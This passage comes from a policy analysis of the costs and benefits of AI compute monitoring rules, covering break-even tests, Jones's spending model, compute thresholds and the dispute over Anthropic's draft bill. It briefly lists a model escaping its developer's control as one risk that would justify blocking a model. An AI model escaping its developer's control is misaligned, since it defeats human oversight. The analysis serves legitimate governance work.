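In the example with poor recognition, q is 3.2 per cent and the benefit is $32 million a year. If the rule also deters a fifth of dangerous attempts, P₁ is 0.8 per cent and the benefit rises to about $226 million a year, most of it from deterrence.

This result deserves some suspicion because it is convenient for anyone defending a weak rule. Deterred attempts leave no record, so the figure of one-fifth would be very hard to check. Some of the people who give up on American providers will rent from foreign ones, and if half of them do, deterrence adds only $97 million instead of $194 million. If officials recognise only one dangerous customer in 20, hackers will probably notice after a few years, and deterrence will fade. The threat of discovery also does little to deter a company that sincerely believes its dangerous model is safe, though it may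 make a careless company keep better records.

### Break-even analysis

For most compute rules, nobody has the data to fill in these formulas. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not try to for the cloud customer rule. It wrote that attackers conceal their activity, so it is hard to know how many attacks have used American cloud services, and that it lacked the data to estimate the benefits in dollars. It called the potential cost of attacks "undoubtedly high" and took the comparison of costs and benefits no further.

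Break-even analysis gets further with the same ignorance. The analyst divides the cost of the rule by the loss it is meant to prevent:

required cut in yearly chance = yearly cost ÷ loss if the disaster happens

The cloud rule would cost $171.7 million a year by the bureau's high estimate. To break even against a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would have to lower the yearly chance of one by about 1 in 5,800. At the low estimate, a reduction of 1 in 3.6 million would be enough. If identity checks cost $500 each, as the Internet Infrastructure Coalition's comparison with banks implies, the rule would cost about $1 billion a year and would have to lower the chance by 1 in 1,000.

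A figure like 1 in 5,800 sounds small, but whether it is small depends on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with. At $171.7 million a year:

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe without the rule | Share of that chance the rule must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | Cannot break even |

To support the rule, someone who puts the yearly chance of such a catastrophe at 1 per cent only has to believe that customer checks would prevent one in 58. If they put the chance at 1 in 10,000, preventing catastrophes would not justify the rule even if the checks worked perfectly, though they might still favour it because it prevents ordinary hacking.

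The method makes a rule's supporters state what they would have to believe for its benefits to justify its costs, but it does not show that they do. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends the method in a 2014 article that the US cyber-security agency quotes in its own proposal for a monitoring rule. He argues that once an agency has written down its assumptions, other people can judge whether they are plausible and test them as evidence arrives.

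### The cyber-incident reporting proposal

That proposal is *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. It would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and banks, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule does not cover AI compute, but it is purely a monitoring rule, and CISA had much better loss data than anyone has for AI.

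CISA estimated the cost at $244.6 million a year, within a range of $225.4 million to $415.4 million. The highest estimate is less than twice the lowest, whereas the highest for the cloud rule is about 620 times the lowest. Over 2023 to 2033, before discounting, industry would pay about $1.4 billion and the government about $1.2 billion. Only $79 million of industry's share would be for writing the reports. Nearly three-quarters would be for time spent reading the rule, including $432 million for firms that would find it does not apply to them. A compute rule with a clear threshold would avoid much of that expense.

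The government's share of the cost is $115.9 million a year once the programme is running, mostly for staff and technology to analyse the reports and pass on warnings. Without that spending, CISA would receive the reports but do little with them.

CISA described how reports would help but gave no total for the benefits. Warnings would let other firms fix a flaw before attackers reached them, or catch an intrusion earlier. Software makers would learn which flaws attackers were using. The police would catch more criminals, which would deter others. CISA also had some evidence on whether firms act on its warnings. The security company Bitsight found that firms were nearly five times as likely to fix a flaw quickly if CISA had issued an alert about it. Some of that difference is probably because CISA tends to publicise flaws that firms would have hurried to fix anyway.

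The agency considered a break-even analysis, discussed the figures it might use, and then asked the public for comments instead of doing the division. The loss figures came from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that had studied 1,893 incidents from 2012 to 2021. Dividing the yearly cost by three of them gives:

| Loss per incident | What the figure describes | Incidents the rule must prevent each year |
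|---|---|---|
| $266,000 | A typical incident (the geometric mean, which a few huge losses barely affect) | About 920 |
| $25 million | The ordinary average | About 10 |
| $52 million | An incident costlier than 95 per cent of the others | About 5 |

CISA leaned towards the last figure, because the rule covers only substantial incidents. The rule would then have to prevent five incidents a year. The agency expected roughly 26,000 reports a year, but only 96 of the incidents in the Cyentia data cost $52 million or more. That is fewer than ten a year, so the rule would have to prevent about half of them. A fairer test uses the total cost of all 1,893 incidents, about $4.7 billion a year, of which the rule would have to prevent about 5 per cent. The data leave out every incident whose cost nobody reported, so the real share is lower, perhaps much lower. CISA could have explained in a paragraph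 that, on these numbers, the rule could plausibly pay for itself.

The missing benefit figures were a bigger problem when CISA compared options. It considered requiring firms to keep records of an incident for six months instead of two years, which would save about $18 million a year, but rejected the idea because the saving "would not justify the sacrifice in benefits". The longer period breaks even if the extra records help prevent one $52 million incident every three years. They might, since investigators sometimes identify an attacker only months after the event, but CISA gave no estimate, so it could not show that two years was better than one year or three.

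The rule is still not in force. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed a legal deadline of October 2025 and sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still pending on 10 November. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden. For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report, and everyone else may do so voluntarily. If the rule takes effect, CISA will be able to compare losses before and after, which an authority that monitors compute to prevent a single catastrophe will not be able to do.

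### What bank monitoring can show

Banks have checked their customers' identities and reported suspicious payments for decades, so they are the obvious precedent for customer checks by cloud providers. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimated cost of $61 billion a year, but judging whether the checks are worthwhile also requires an estimate of their benefits.

Counts of reports and seizures do not measure the harm prevented either. American financial firms file millions of suspicious-activity reports a year, but these are an input to enforcement, and firms have a reason to file too many if the penalty for missing a criminal is heavy. Money that the police seize is mostly a transfer from criminals to the state or to victims. The benefit of the checks is the fraud or trafficking they prevent, and they break even only if they prevent at least $61 billion of such harm a year, minus what banks would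 spend on checks without the law. To estimate the harm prevented, an analyst would have to compare crime in places or periods with stricter and looser checks, and allow for criminals who moved their money elsewhere.

Even a good estimate of what monitoring prevents at banks would apply only partly to cloud providers. A bank sees the payment itself, which is often the suspicious act, while a cloud provider sees that a customer is using chips but usually not why. A hacker can spread work across cheap servers at several providers, much as a launderer divides a large sum into many small payments. Training a very large model is harder to hide this way.

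The number of customers screened also matters. If a system wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless customers, screening 2 million cloud customers produces 20,000 false alarms, which officials will skim. If it screens only the 500 customers that rent the most chips, officials can properly investigate all five false alarms. Experience with banks is therefore a reasonable guide to customer checks that target ordinary hackers, but a poor guide to checks on the few customers who could train a very large model, where recognition should be better and the total cost far lower.

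Monitoring AI also differs from monitoring for money laundering in how much feedback is available. Money laundering happens every day, so investigators can find out which warning signs were useful and drop the rest. There will not be enough AI catastrophes to learn this about the warning signs for them.

### Putting a value on catastrophe

The break-even calculation assumed a loss of $1 trillion. For disasters that kill people, officials use the value of a statistical life to put a dollar figure on the deaths. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of death this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer these amounts from evidence such as the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies routinely use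 a value of about $10 million or more. At $10 million per death, a disaster that killed 100,000 Americans would count as a loss of $1 trillion, before any damage to property.

Deaths dominate most estimates of this kind. *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, a paper on what people would pay to prevent disasters, points out that most people would pay far more to avoid a 5 per cent chance of dying than a 5 per cent drop in consumption. An estimate that counted only lost output would leave out most of what people care about.

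The value of a statistical life describes what people pay to avoid small risks. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than average annual GDP per person in the United States, which is about $85,000, but people could pay it over many years, as they do with a house. At the same rate, avoiding a 50 per cent risk would cost each person $5 million, which hardly anyone could pay. For large risks, an analyst therefore has to model what people can afford.

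In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) use standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They are replying in part to longtermists, who think people should give heavy weight to effects on the far future. One longtermist argument is that extinction would prevent so many future lives that humanity should reduce the risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify too much sacrifice for a democratic government to act on it, and that governments do not need it.

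The arithmetic is short. About 340 million people live in the United States. Lowering the chance that a catastrophe kills all of them by a tenth of a percentage point saves 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. A programme that achieved this for $400 billion would return more than eight times its cost, with no value placed on anybody not yet born. (These numbers are an illustration, not the chapter's own.)

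*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* gives longtermism a supplementary role. If people alive today are willing to pay for projects aimed mainly at the long-term future, governments should fund them, as they might fund anything else voters want. The chapter also argues that longtermists should commit, in politics, to a catastrophe policy driven by cost-benefit analysis. Many more people can accept a case for prevention made on this basis, since they need only value their own lives as safety regulators already do. They would still have to believe that the programme would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point.

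### Jones's estimate for AI

Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins by comparing the risk from advanced AI with Covid-19. By his figures, the disease killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened, and the United States in effect spent about 4 per cent of a year's GDP, in lost economic activity, to avoid it. If advanced AI poses at least as large a risk, similar spending might make sense. Jones concedes that nobody showed that 4 per cent was the right amount, and he builds a model to find a better answer.

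In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years, and either kills everyone or passes. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million equals about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Multiplying inputs that Jones considers cautious (an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a value of life of 180 years) gives 1.8 per cent of income.

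The full model needs a formula for how the risk falls with spending x:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α sets how fast spending removes that share. In the baseline case, δ₀ is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The baseline also assumes that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year and care only about themselves. The best choice is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

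The jump from 1.8 to 15.8 per cent comes mainly from the assumed effectiveness of spending. In the baseline case, 1 per cent more spending lowers the risk by 0.275 per cent, about 27 times the figure in the cautious calculation. Nobody, including Jones, has data for this input. The best share falls to 7.2 per cent if a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, to 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk is removable at all, and to 8.3 per cent if the value of life is halved to $5 million. It rises to 29.5 per cent if the calculation also counts one future generation, the same size as the present one.

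Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs, and zero in the 33.1 per cent where the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. A government does not know which run describes the real world, so it has to choose the single amount that does best across all of them, which is a different calculation from averaging the best amount for each run. On Jones's ranges, the single amount would still be more than zero.

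The initial risk is the most contested input. Jones's 1 per cent is low by the standards of people who work on AI. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues (2024), which Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Such answers are opinions about an event that has never happened, and they do not all refer to the next ten years. Keeping Jones's other baseline inputs and changing only the risk gives:

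| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |
| 5% | 32.6% |

The rows for 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent are Jones's results, and the others come from solving the same equation. The answer rises from zero to a twelfth of the economy as the risk increases from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent. No survey or forecasting method can distinguish those two probabilities for an event of this kind.

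How much to spend on AI risk also depends on the other risks a government faces. If a pandemic, a nuclear war and three other dangers each justified spending 15.8 per cent of GDP on their own, paying for all of them along with AI would take about 95 per cent. Each payment leaves people poorer and makes the next one harder to bear, so a government has to assess large risks together. Jones expects the AI figure to change little if the other risks are small.

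The model also assumes that AI develops at the same pace however much people spend. Its results therefore apply to added safeguards, including monitoring, but not to slowing AI down, which involves a trade-off that Jones examined in a 2024 paper. The model has only one kind of spending, so a finding that 8 per cent of GDP would be well spent on reducing the risk does not justify spending on customer checks if they do not reduce the risk.

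The same values make the break-even test very easy for a single rule to pass. If the catastrophe is the death of every American, the loss is $3.4 quadrillion, and the cloud rule, which costs $171.7 million a year, has to lower the yearly chance by only about 1 in 20 million. Nobody could show that the rule does this, or rule out that it raises the chance by as much, for instance by sending customers to foreign providers that American officials cannot monitor. When the required effect is this small, the test no longer separates good rules from bad ones, and the analyst has to go back to the chain and ask whether anyone would observe the dangerous activity, recognise it and stop it in time.

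## Choosing which compute and activities to cover

A wider monitoring rule costs more and usually catches more dangers, so officials have to decide how much to cover. Suppose a government wants developers to test and report on every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and complying costs each covered firm $2 million a year. The figures below are invented, and dollar amounts are in millions per year.

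| Threshold (FLOP) | Firms covered | Total cost | Harm averted | Net benefit | Added cost | Added benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 5 | 10 | 500 | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| 10^26 | 20 | 40 | 560 | 520 | 30 | 60 |
| 10^25 | 100 | 200 | 580 | 380 | 160 | 20 |

The widest rule averts more harm than it costs, but its last extension costs more than the harm it averts, as in the earlier example of data-centre reports. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 covers 80 more firms and costs another $160 million a year, but averts only another $20 million in harm. The country would therefore be $140 million a year better off with the threshold at 10^26.

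The extension isn't worth making because each extra firm would have to spend $2 million to avert only $250,000 of harm. Officials could make it worthwhile by asking less of the smaller firms. If those 80 firms only had to run a short screening test for $50,000 each, and the three whose models did worryingly well then took on the full duties, the extension would cost $10 million. If the screening missed a tenth of the danger, the extension would still avert $18 million of harm, which is more than it would cost.

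The harm figures are, as usual, the least reliable input. If they were ten times larger, the extension's benefits would exceed its costs even with full duties for everyone. The best threshold also depends on how the danger is divided between large and small models, and the table is based on the assumption that the largest models pose most of it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a law and technology journal, offers some support for that assumption. More training compute predictably lowers a model's error rate, and new abilities sometimes appear abruptly as models grow. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, could hardly do arithmetic, but versions trained with more than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP did far better than chance. If dangerous abilities arrive the same way, they will probably appear first in the largest models. Sceptics attribute the jumps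 to all-or-nothing scoring, which treats a nearly correct sum as wrong, and say a smoother measure would show steady progress. Even if they are right, all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate for dangerous abilities, such as producing a recipe for a pathogen, which either works or doesn't.

### Which computers to cover

A threshold on training compute determines whether a developer has to report. An authority that does not trust developers to report honestly also has to monitor computers, and it needs to know which ones could train a model that reaches the threshold. The table shows how long a single cluster of H100s would take to reach each threshold at 40 per cent of full speed.

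| Number of H100s | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 1 | 790 years | 7,900 years | 79,000 years |

If no developer will spend more than a year training a model, a site needs about 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP on its own and about 800 to reach 10^25. Lowering the threshold tenfold therefore means monitoring sites a tenth of the size, and there are many more of those.

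Large data centres are the obvious place to start because they are easy to find and host nearly all of the largest training runs, so each inspection covers a lot of potential danger. Covering smaller clusters would catch more post-training and some specialised models, but these clusters belong to universities, hospitals and ordinary companies as well as AI developers, so most inspections would find nothing of interest.

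The year-long limit assumes that each site works alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that developers may increasingly be able to spread one training run over many sites, so smaller sites would matter. They expect developers who face no restrictions to keep using a few large data centres. But anyone who breaks a ban on large training runs will try to hide, and so has a reason to spread the work. An authority that only requires reports can therefore leave out many small sites that it would have to monitor under a ban.

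Covering cloud accounts brings in developers who rent all their chips. Limiting the checks to customers who rent thousands of AI chips at once keeps the cost and the number of false alarms low, but a customer can stay under the limit by splitting an order between providers. The authority could detect this by collecting the names of large customers from every provider and adding up their orders, which costs little when the list is short.

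Consumer chips are the easiest to leave out. A single H100 would need centuries to reach 10^25 FLOP, and most gaming chips are slower. Monitoring them would mean monitoring what people do at home, which would severely invade their privacy and catch very little large-scale training. American export controls already separate AI chips from other chips, and Scher and Thiergart suggest doing the same for monitoring and exempting data centres with only a small number of AI chips. An authority would need to revisit the list of exempt chips as gaming hardware improves.

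### Which activities to cover

Pre-training is the simplest activity to cover. A developer usually does it once for each model, over weeks or months, and can estimate the total compute in advance.

Developers do not agree on which compute to count. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, most estimates of training compute include only the final pre-training run and leave out earlier test runs and post-training. The European Union's AI Act counts all the compute that goes into improving a model before release, including the generation of artificial training data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for post-training. Its model exceeds a 10^26 threshold only if post-training is counted. Counting all of this compute captures more of what makes a model capable, but the developer has to keep records of many smaller jobs and may not know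 the total until shortly before release.

Post-training also raises the question of who should report, since one company often modifies a model that another trained. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a large model as a new one if somebody fine-tuned it (trained it further for a particular purpose) with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Very few companies modify models on that scale, so the clause would have cost little, but it would have missed the small changes that Barnett and Scher worry about. A limit low enough to catch those would cover thousands of companies that adapt open models for purposes such as customer service.

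Inference is even harder to cover with a threshold. One request uses so little compute that a limit on single requests would catch nothing. A limit on total inference compute would mostly catch popular products, because a model with hundreds of millions of users can eventually use far more compute for inference than its developer used to train it. But leaving inference out has become riskier. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* points out that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a question, so training compute understates what they can do.

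Registering large inference clusters may make more sense than counting requests. The authority would know where thousands of copies of a model could work on one task, without reading anyone's messages. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make such clusters cheaper to check. An operator could link the chips in small groups of, say, 128, and keep the connections between groups too slow for training but fast enough to send text. An authority that had inspected the cabling could then spend much less on checking for hidden training runs. The design would require physical access and some changes to existing equipment, and the operator could not later use the cluster for training.

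### How a fixed threshold ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then

compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the same model would take 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in two years. The research predates 2025, so the current rate could well be different.

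The Biden administration first used the 10^26 FLOP threshold in October 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. By December 2026, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 using about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the threefold rate, or about 6 × 10^24 at the slower one, so even a threshold of 10^25 would not cover the new model.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. The Center for Data Innovation reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025. It also cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024, and at that pace developers reach 10^25 FLOP about a year and a half before 10^26. Applying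 that lag to Epoch's projection gives a very rough estimate of about 80 models above 10^25 by 2027.

So a fixed threshold becomes too high to catch a given ability and too low to single out the leading models. Officials who want to correct it have to decide which problem matters more, because fixing the first means lowering the threshold and fixing the second means raising it. The table shows a threshold of 10^26 FLOP adjusted in each direction, assuming that efficiency improves threefold a year and that leading developers use four times as much compute each year.

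| Years from now | Threshold that keeps covering the same ability | Threshold that stays equally close to the leading models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^27 |

A falling threshold makes sense if the danger comes from an ability that stays dangerous, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. The five-hundredth model that can do this is nearly as useful to a terrorist as the first. A rising threshold makes sense if the danger comes from abilities nobody has seen before, since only the leading models are likely to have those, or if defences improve so quickly that last year's models can no longer do much damage. Both kinds of danger seem real, which is an argument for having both a low threshold that triggers a cheap test for specific abilities and a high threshold, rising over time, that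 triggers close study of the newest models.

The marginal comparison also changes over time. In the invented example, models between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP accounted for $60 million of the harm averted. If efficiency tripled each year, developers could build equally capable models with roughly a tenth of the compute after about two years. Extending the rule from 10^26 to 10^25 would then avert about $60 million of harm instead of $20 million, and after four years it might avert $500 million. If the extension still covered 80 extra firms at a cost of $160 million, it would be well worth making by then. But if the number of extra firms doubled every two years, the cost would reach $640 million and still exceed the harm averted.

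Lawmakers have tried several ways to keep a compute threshold current. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold to reflect better algorithms and hardware. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires only a yearly reassessment. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold that officials correct annually is up to three times too high just before each correction, which is tolerable. If a legislature takes several years to act, the threshold could be wrong by a factor of 30 or more.

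According to *thoughts on sb 1047*, the vetoed California bill covered large models and also smaller ones that developers expected to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in 2024. This clause would have adjusted for better algorithms without any official action. But it relied on developers to predict their models' performance, and those who wanted to avoid the rules would have had good reason to underestimate it.

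### Capability, spending and company size

Compute remains an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training and an inspector can check it afterwards. A compute threshold also leaves out most small developers, since large training runs are expensive. The main fault of compute is that it measures what goes into a model rather than how dangerous the model is. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using a threshold to decide what to examine more closely, and judging the danger during that examination.

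A capability threshold applies to any model that can do something dangerous, however much compute went into it, so better algorithms do not make it obsolete. It also covers models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one and gets much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition with industry and update it regularly.

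Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it is trained, so even developers of harmless models would have to pay for tests, and officials would get no advance notice of a dangerous training run. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the science of testing models was still young and that officials might remain unable to verify many important properties.

The EU combines the two. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, but lets the developer show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A developer will presumably do so only when producing the evidence costs less than complying with the duties it would avoid. This approach removes some harmless models from the rule without requiring every small developer to run tests.

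Governments can also base the threshold on spending. Spending appears in a company's accounts, and a rule for companies with large budgets applies to those that can most easily afford it. A yearly total also includes the experiments, post-training and inference that a count of one training run's compute leaves out. But spending is a poor guide to danger, because a retailer may spend billions of dollars on systems that recommend products, while a small team with a stolen or distilled model may spend almost nothing.

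Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating companies more than individual models. The rules would cover a company if, for example, its yearly spending on AI research or compute passed a certain amount, and they would often concern its procedures and activities. This approach suits risks that do not come from a single model, such as poor security or careless internal use of unreleased models. It also avoids most arguments about whether a modified model counts as a new one. Its weakness, shared by any spending threshold, is that it does not cover a small company with one dangerous model.

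The table uses four hypothetical developers to show how much the choice matters. Its spending threshold is $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

| Developer | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above spending threshold | Above capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: 10^27 FLOP, spends $8 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with a harmless model: 2 × 10^25 FLOP, spends $100 million | Yes | No | No | No |
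| Retailer with a harmless model: 5 × 10^24 FLOP, spends $3 billion | No | No | Yes | No |
| Small team with a dangerous distilled model: 10^24 FLOP, spends $5 million | No | No | No | Yes |

Every threshold covers the leading laboratory, so the choice between them depends on how they treat the start-up, the retailer and the small team. A rule that covers only developers above both 10^25 FLOP and the spending threshold exempts the start-up and the retailer, but it still misses the small team. Only the capability threshold covers that team, and only if somebody tests its model.

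American lawmakers have mostly combined compute thresholds with financial ones. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules to developers of such models with at least $500 million in revenue. Illinois uses the same definition of a frontier model. New York originally set a floor of $100 million in compute costs and covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language. This simplified compliance for companies that operate in several states, but New York's law no longer covers the distilled models.

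### The dispute over Anthropic's draft

The choice of threshold became a public argument in the United States in October 2026, after the news site Politico published a confidential draft AI safety bill. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating the draft in Congress. The draft was based on a policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June.

No member of Congress appears to have adopted the draft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that on 7 December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described it as less than a formal bill. Amodei had not read the text. He said that staff wrote it after requests from some congressional offices, and that the staff went beyond what they were supposed to do. The company has promised to rewrite at least the part that would override state laws. The main rival,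 the FRONTIER Act, is a formal bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the draft's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the threshold was about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small firms (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

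This argument is about marginal costs and benefits, and the invented figures above would support it. The point about fixed costs is also sound. If compliance cost $2 million a year, it would take 10 per cent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $20 million, but 0.02 per cent if it were $10 billion.

But Anthropic's framework covers developers above 10^25 FLOP only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Sacks's objection mostly fails if the draft keeps this financial condition, but is strong if the draft drops it. Under the condition, a start-up that spends $100 million would be exempt, and for the smallest company that qualified by revenue, $2 million would be 0.4 per cent of its AI income. California already applies its strictest rules to companies with $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26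 FLOP, so the lower threshold would mainly add rich companies whose largest models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and there are probably few of those.

A model trained with 100 times less compute than the leading models is not necessarily safe. The framework notes that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually be better. If training efficiency triples each year, 10^25 FLOP now produces a model roughly as capable as 10^26 FLOP did two years ago. Developers have since released many models at or above that level without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that full duties at 10^25 FLOP would prevent little harm today. It is weaker evidence about the next few years, when many more people will be able to train and modify such models.

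A threshold that suits 2026 will therefore need changing, and critics who find the proposed rules too weak have a good case on this point. The June framework would require a government agency to review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, complains that the leaked draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for the evaluators who examine models or for what counts as a safe model. With many state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim also objects that evaluators could certify themselves. If developers then hired the most lenient evaluators, the rule would cost nearly as much but avert much less harm, whatever the threshold.

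### The bar for blocking a model

The draft also sets a threshold for harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

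The two halves of that bar set different dollar thresholds. At the value of about $10 million per life that Jones reports for US agencies, 51 deaths are worth $510 million, about half the damage that would justify blocking a model. The two would match only if a life were worth about $20 million. The gap is wider for serious injuries, which the draft counts the same as deaths but officials normally value at a fraction of a death. The table below uses an invented value of $1 million per serious injury.

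| Expected event | Value of deaths and injuries | Damage | Total loss | Above the bar? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 serious injuries | $51 million | 0 | $51 million | Yes |
| 51 deaths | $510 million | 0 | $510 million | Yes |
| 49 deaths and heavy damage | $490 million | $999 million | $1,489 million | No |
| Damage only | 0 | $1,001 million | $1,001 million | Yes |

The costliest of the four events is the only one that would not justify blocking the model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) mocks nearly the same case. Every threshold produces odd results near the line, but this result comes from testing deaths and damage separately. A single threshold for the two combined would avoid it.

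One reason to keep the simpler version is that legislators may want to protect lives more strictly than property. Another is that a judge in an emergency can count likely victims faster than an economist can put a monetary value on the harm to them. Neither reason justifies counting an injury as much as a death, though erring in that direction at least makes dangerous models easier to block.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the thresholds in its draft bill came directly from California law, so Anthropic did not derive them from an estimate of costs and benefits. He also said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and describes the thresholds as a compromise between people who feared AI and wanted them lower and an industry that wanted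 them higher. Mowshowitz thinks recent AI incidents have strengthened the case for lower thresholds.

The procedure may matter more than the numbers. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. Cimino compares this to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and argues that the government could abuse a power to halt models. Mowshowitz replies that those hazards are ordinary, but a mistake with advanced AI could be permanent, so the government should be able to block a model immediately and defend the decision in court afterwards.

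According to Hashim, the draft would also require the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft would not require the court to consider the harm to the public if the model stayed in use. The court would not ignore that harm entirely, because it would have to find a serious risk before issuing an order. But a risk of 60 deaths and a risk of 60 million would both meet that threshold, and the draft does not instruct the court to treat them differently when weighing them against the developer's losses.

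## Deciding what to permit, delay or prohibit

The main cost of a restriction is that it delays or prevents benefits from AI, and the gain is that it delays or eliminates a risk. An analyst has to work out whether each effect is temporary or permanent, because this enormously changes the size of the cost or gain.

Suppose a new generation of AI would bring a country $100 billion a year indefinitely. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, this income is worth about $3.3 trillion today. A one-year delay would cost about $97 billion, and a permanent prohibition would cost the whole $3.3 trillion.

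Suppose the same AI also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster when it arrives, an expected loss of $200 billion. If the chance is still 2 per cent after a year's delay, the delay saves only about $6 billion, from discounting. If developers use the year to halve the chance, the delay saves about $103 billion, slightly more than it costs. A delay is therefore worth little unless somebody uses the time to make the AI safer.

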